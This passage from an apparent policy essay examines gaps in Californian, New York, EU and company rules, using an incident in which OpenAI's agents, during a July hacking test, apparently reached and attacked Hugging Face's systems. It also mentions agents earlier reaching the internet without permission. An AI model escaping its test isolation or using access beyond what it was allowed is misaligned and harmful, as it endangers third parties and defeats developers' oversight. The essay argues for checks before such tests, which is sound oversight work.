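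Even if the reporting duty applied, it would not have protected Hugging Face. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and OpenAI did not connect the attack with its agents until 20 July, so its deadline would have been 4 August. New York's 72-hour limit would have made the deadline 23 July, ten days after Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access.

The EU's rules have a similar gap. Under the Act, developers of models with systemic risk must consider dangers that arise during development, but its duties apply mainly to models put on the EU market. A research prototype that its developer never sells probably falls outside most of them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European rules, covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might get around oversight.

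Many people who want stronger checks before release would leave this gap open. An opinion article in Observer argues that companies should keep developing more capable models but test them thoroughly before selling them, as drug companies do. The American AI Security Act also ties its review to release, so neither the Act nor the testing the article proposes would have applied to the July test.

However, the comparison with drugs supports an earlier check. Before testing a new compound on people in the United States, a drug company must send the FDA its laboratory results and a plan for the trial, then wait 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. The FDA controls the experiment as well as the sale because the experiment can hurt people. By the same reasoning, before running a test in which AI agents practise breaking into computers, a developer should have to show that the agents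 cannot reach other people's computers.

OpenAI's proposal comes closest to this, if the safety case covers testing and internal use as well as training. Buhl and colleagues' principle also applies, since they include development and say that safety cases can inform decisions about internal deployment. Under either approach, somebody would have had to argue before the July test that its isolation would hold. A sceptical reviewer could have pointed out that in May an OpenAI team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission.

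Westover's limits would reduce risky research without anyone needing to predict how it might go wrong. But the six-month rule restricts which models a company may use for AI research, and testing a new model's hacking skills might not count as such use. A cap on computing power would leave less of it for these tests, but even a small test can go wrong.

The lighter approach is weakest for dangerous tests, because monitoring released products misses them and the people at risk may not know that a test is taking place. Its supporters can point to the accord, which calls for controls during both training and use, including controls that keep models from hacking into other systems. The six companies are due to hire auditors by 31 December, and these auditors could check whether a dangerous test is adequately isolated before it starts. If they find that it isn't, the accord leaves it to a committee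 of the company's own board to insist on repairs.
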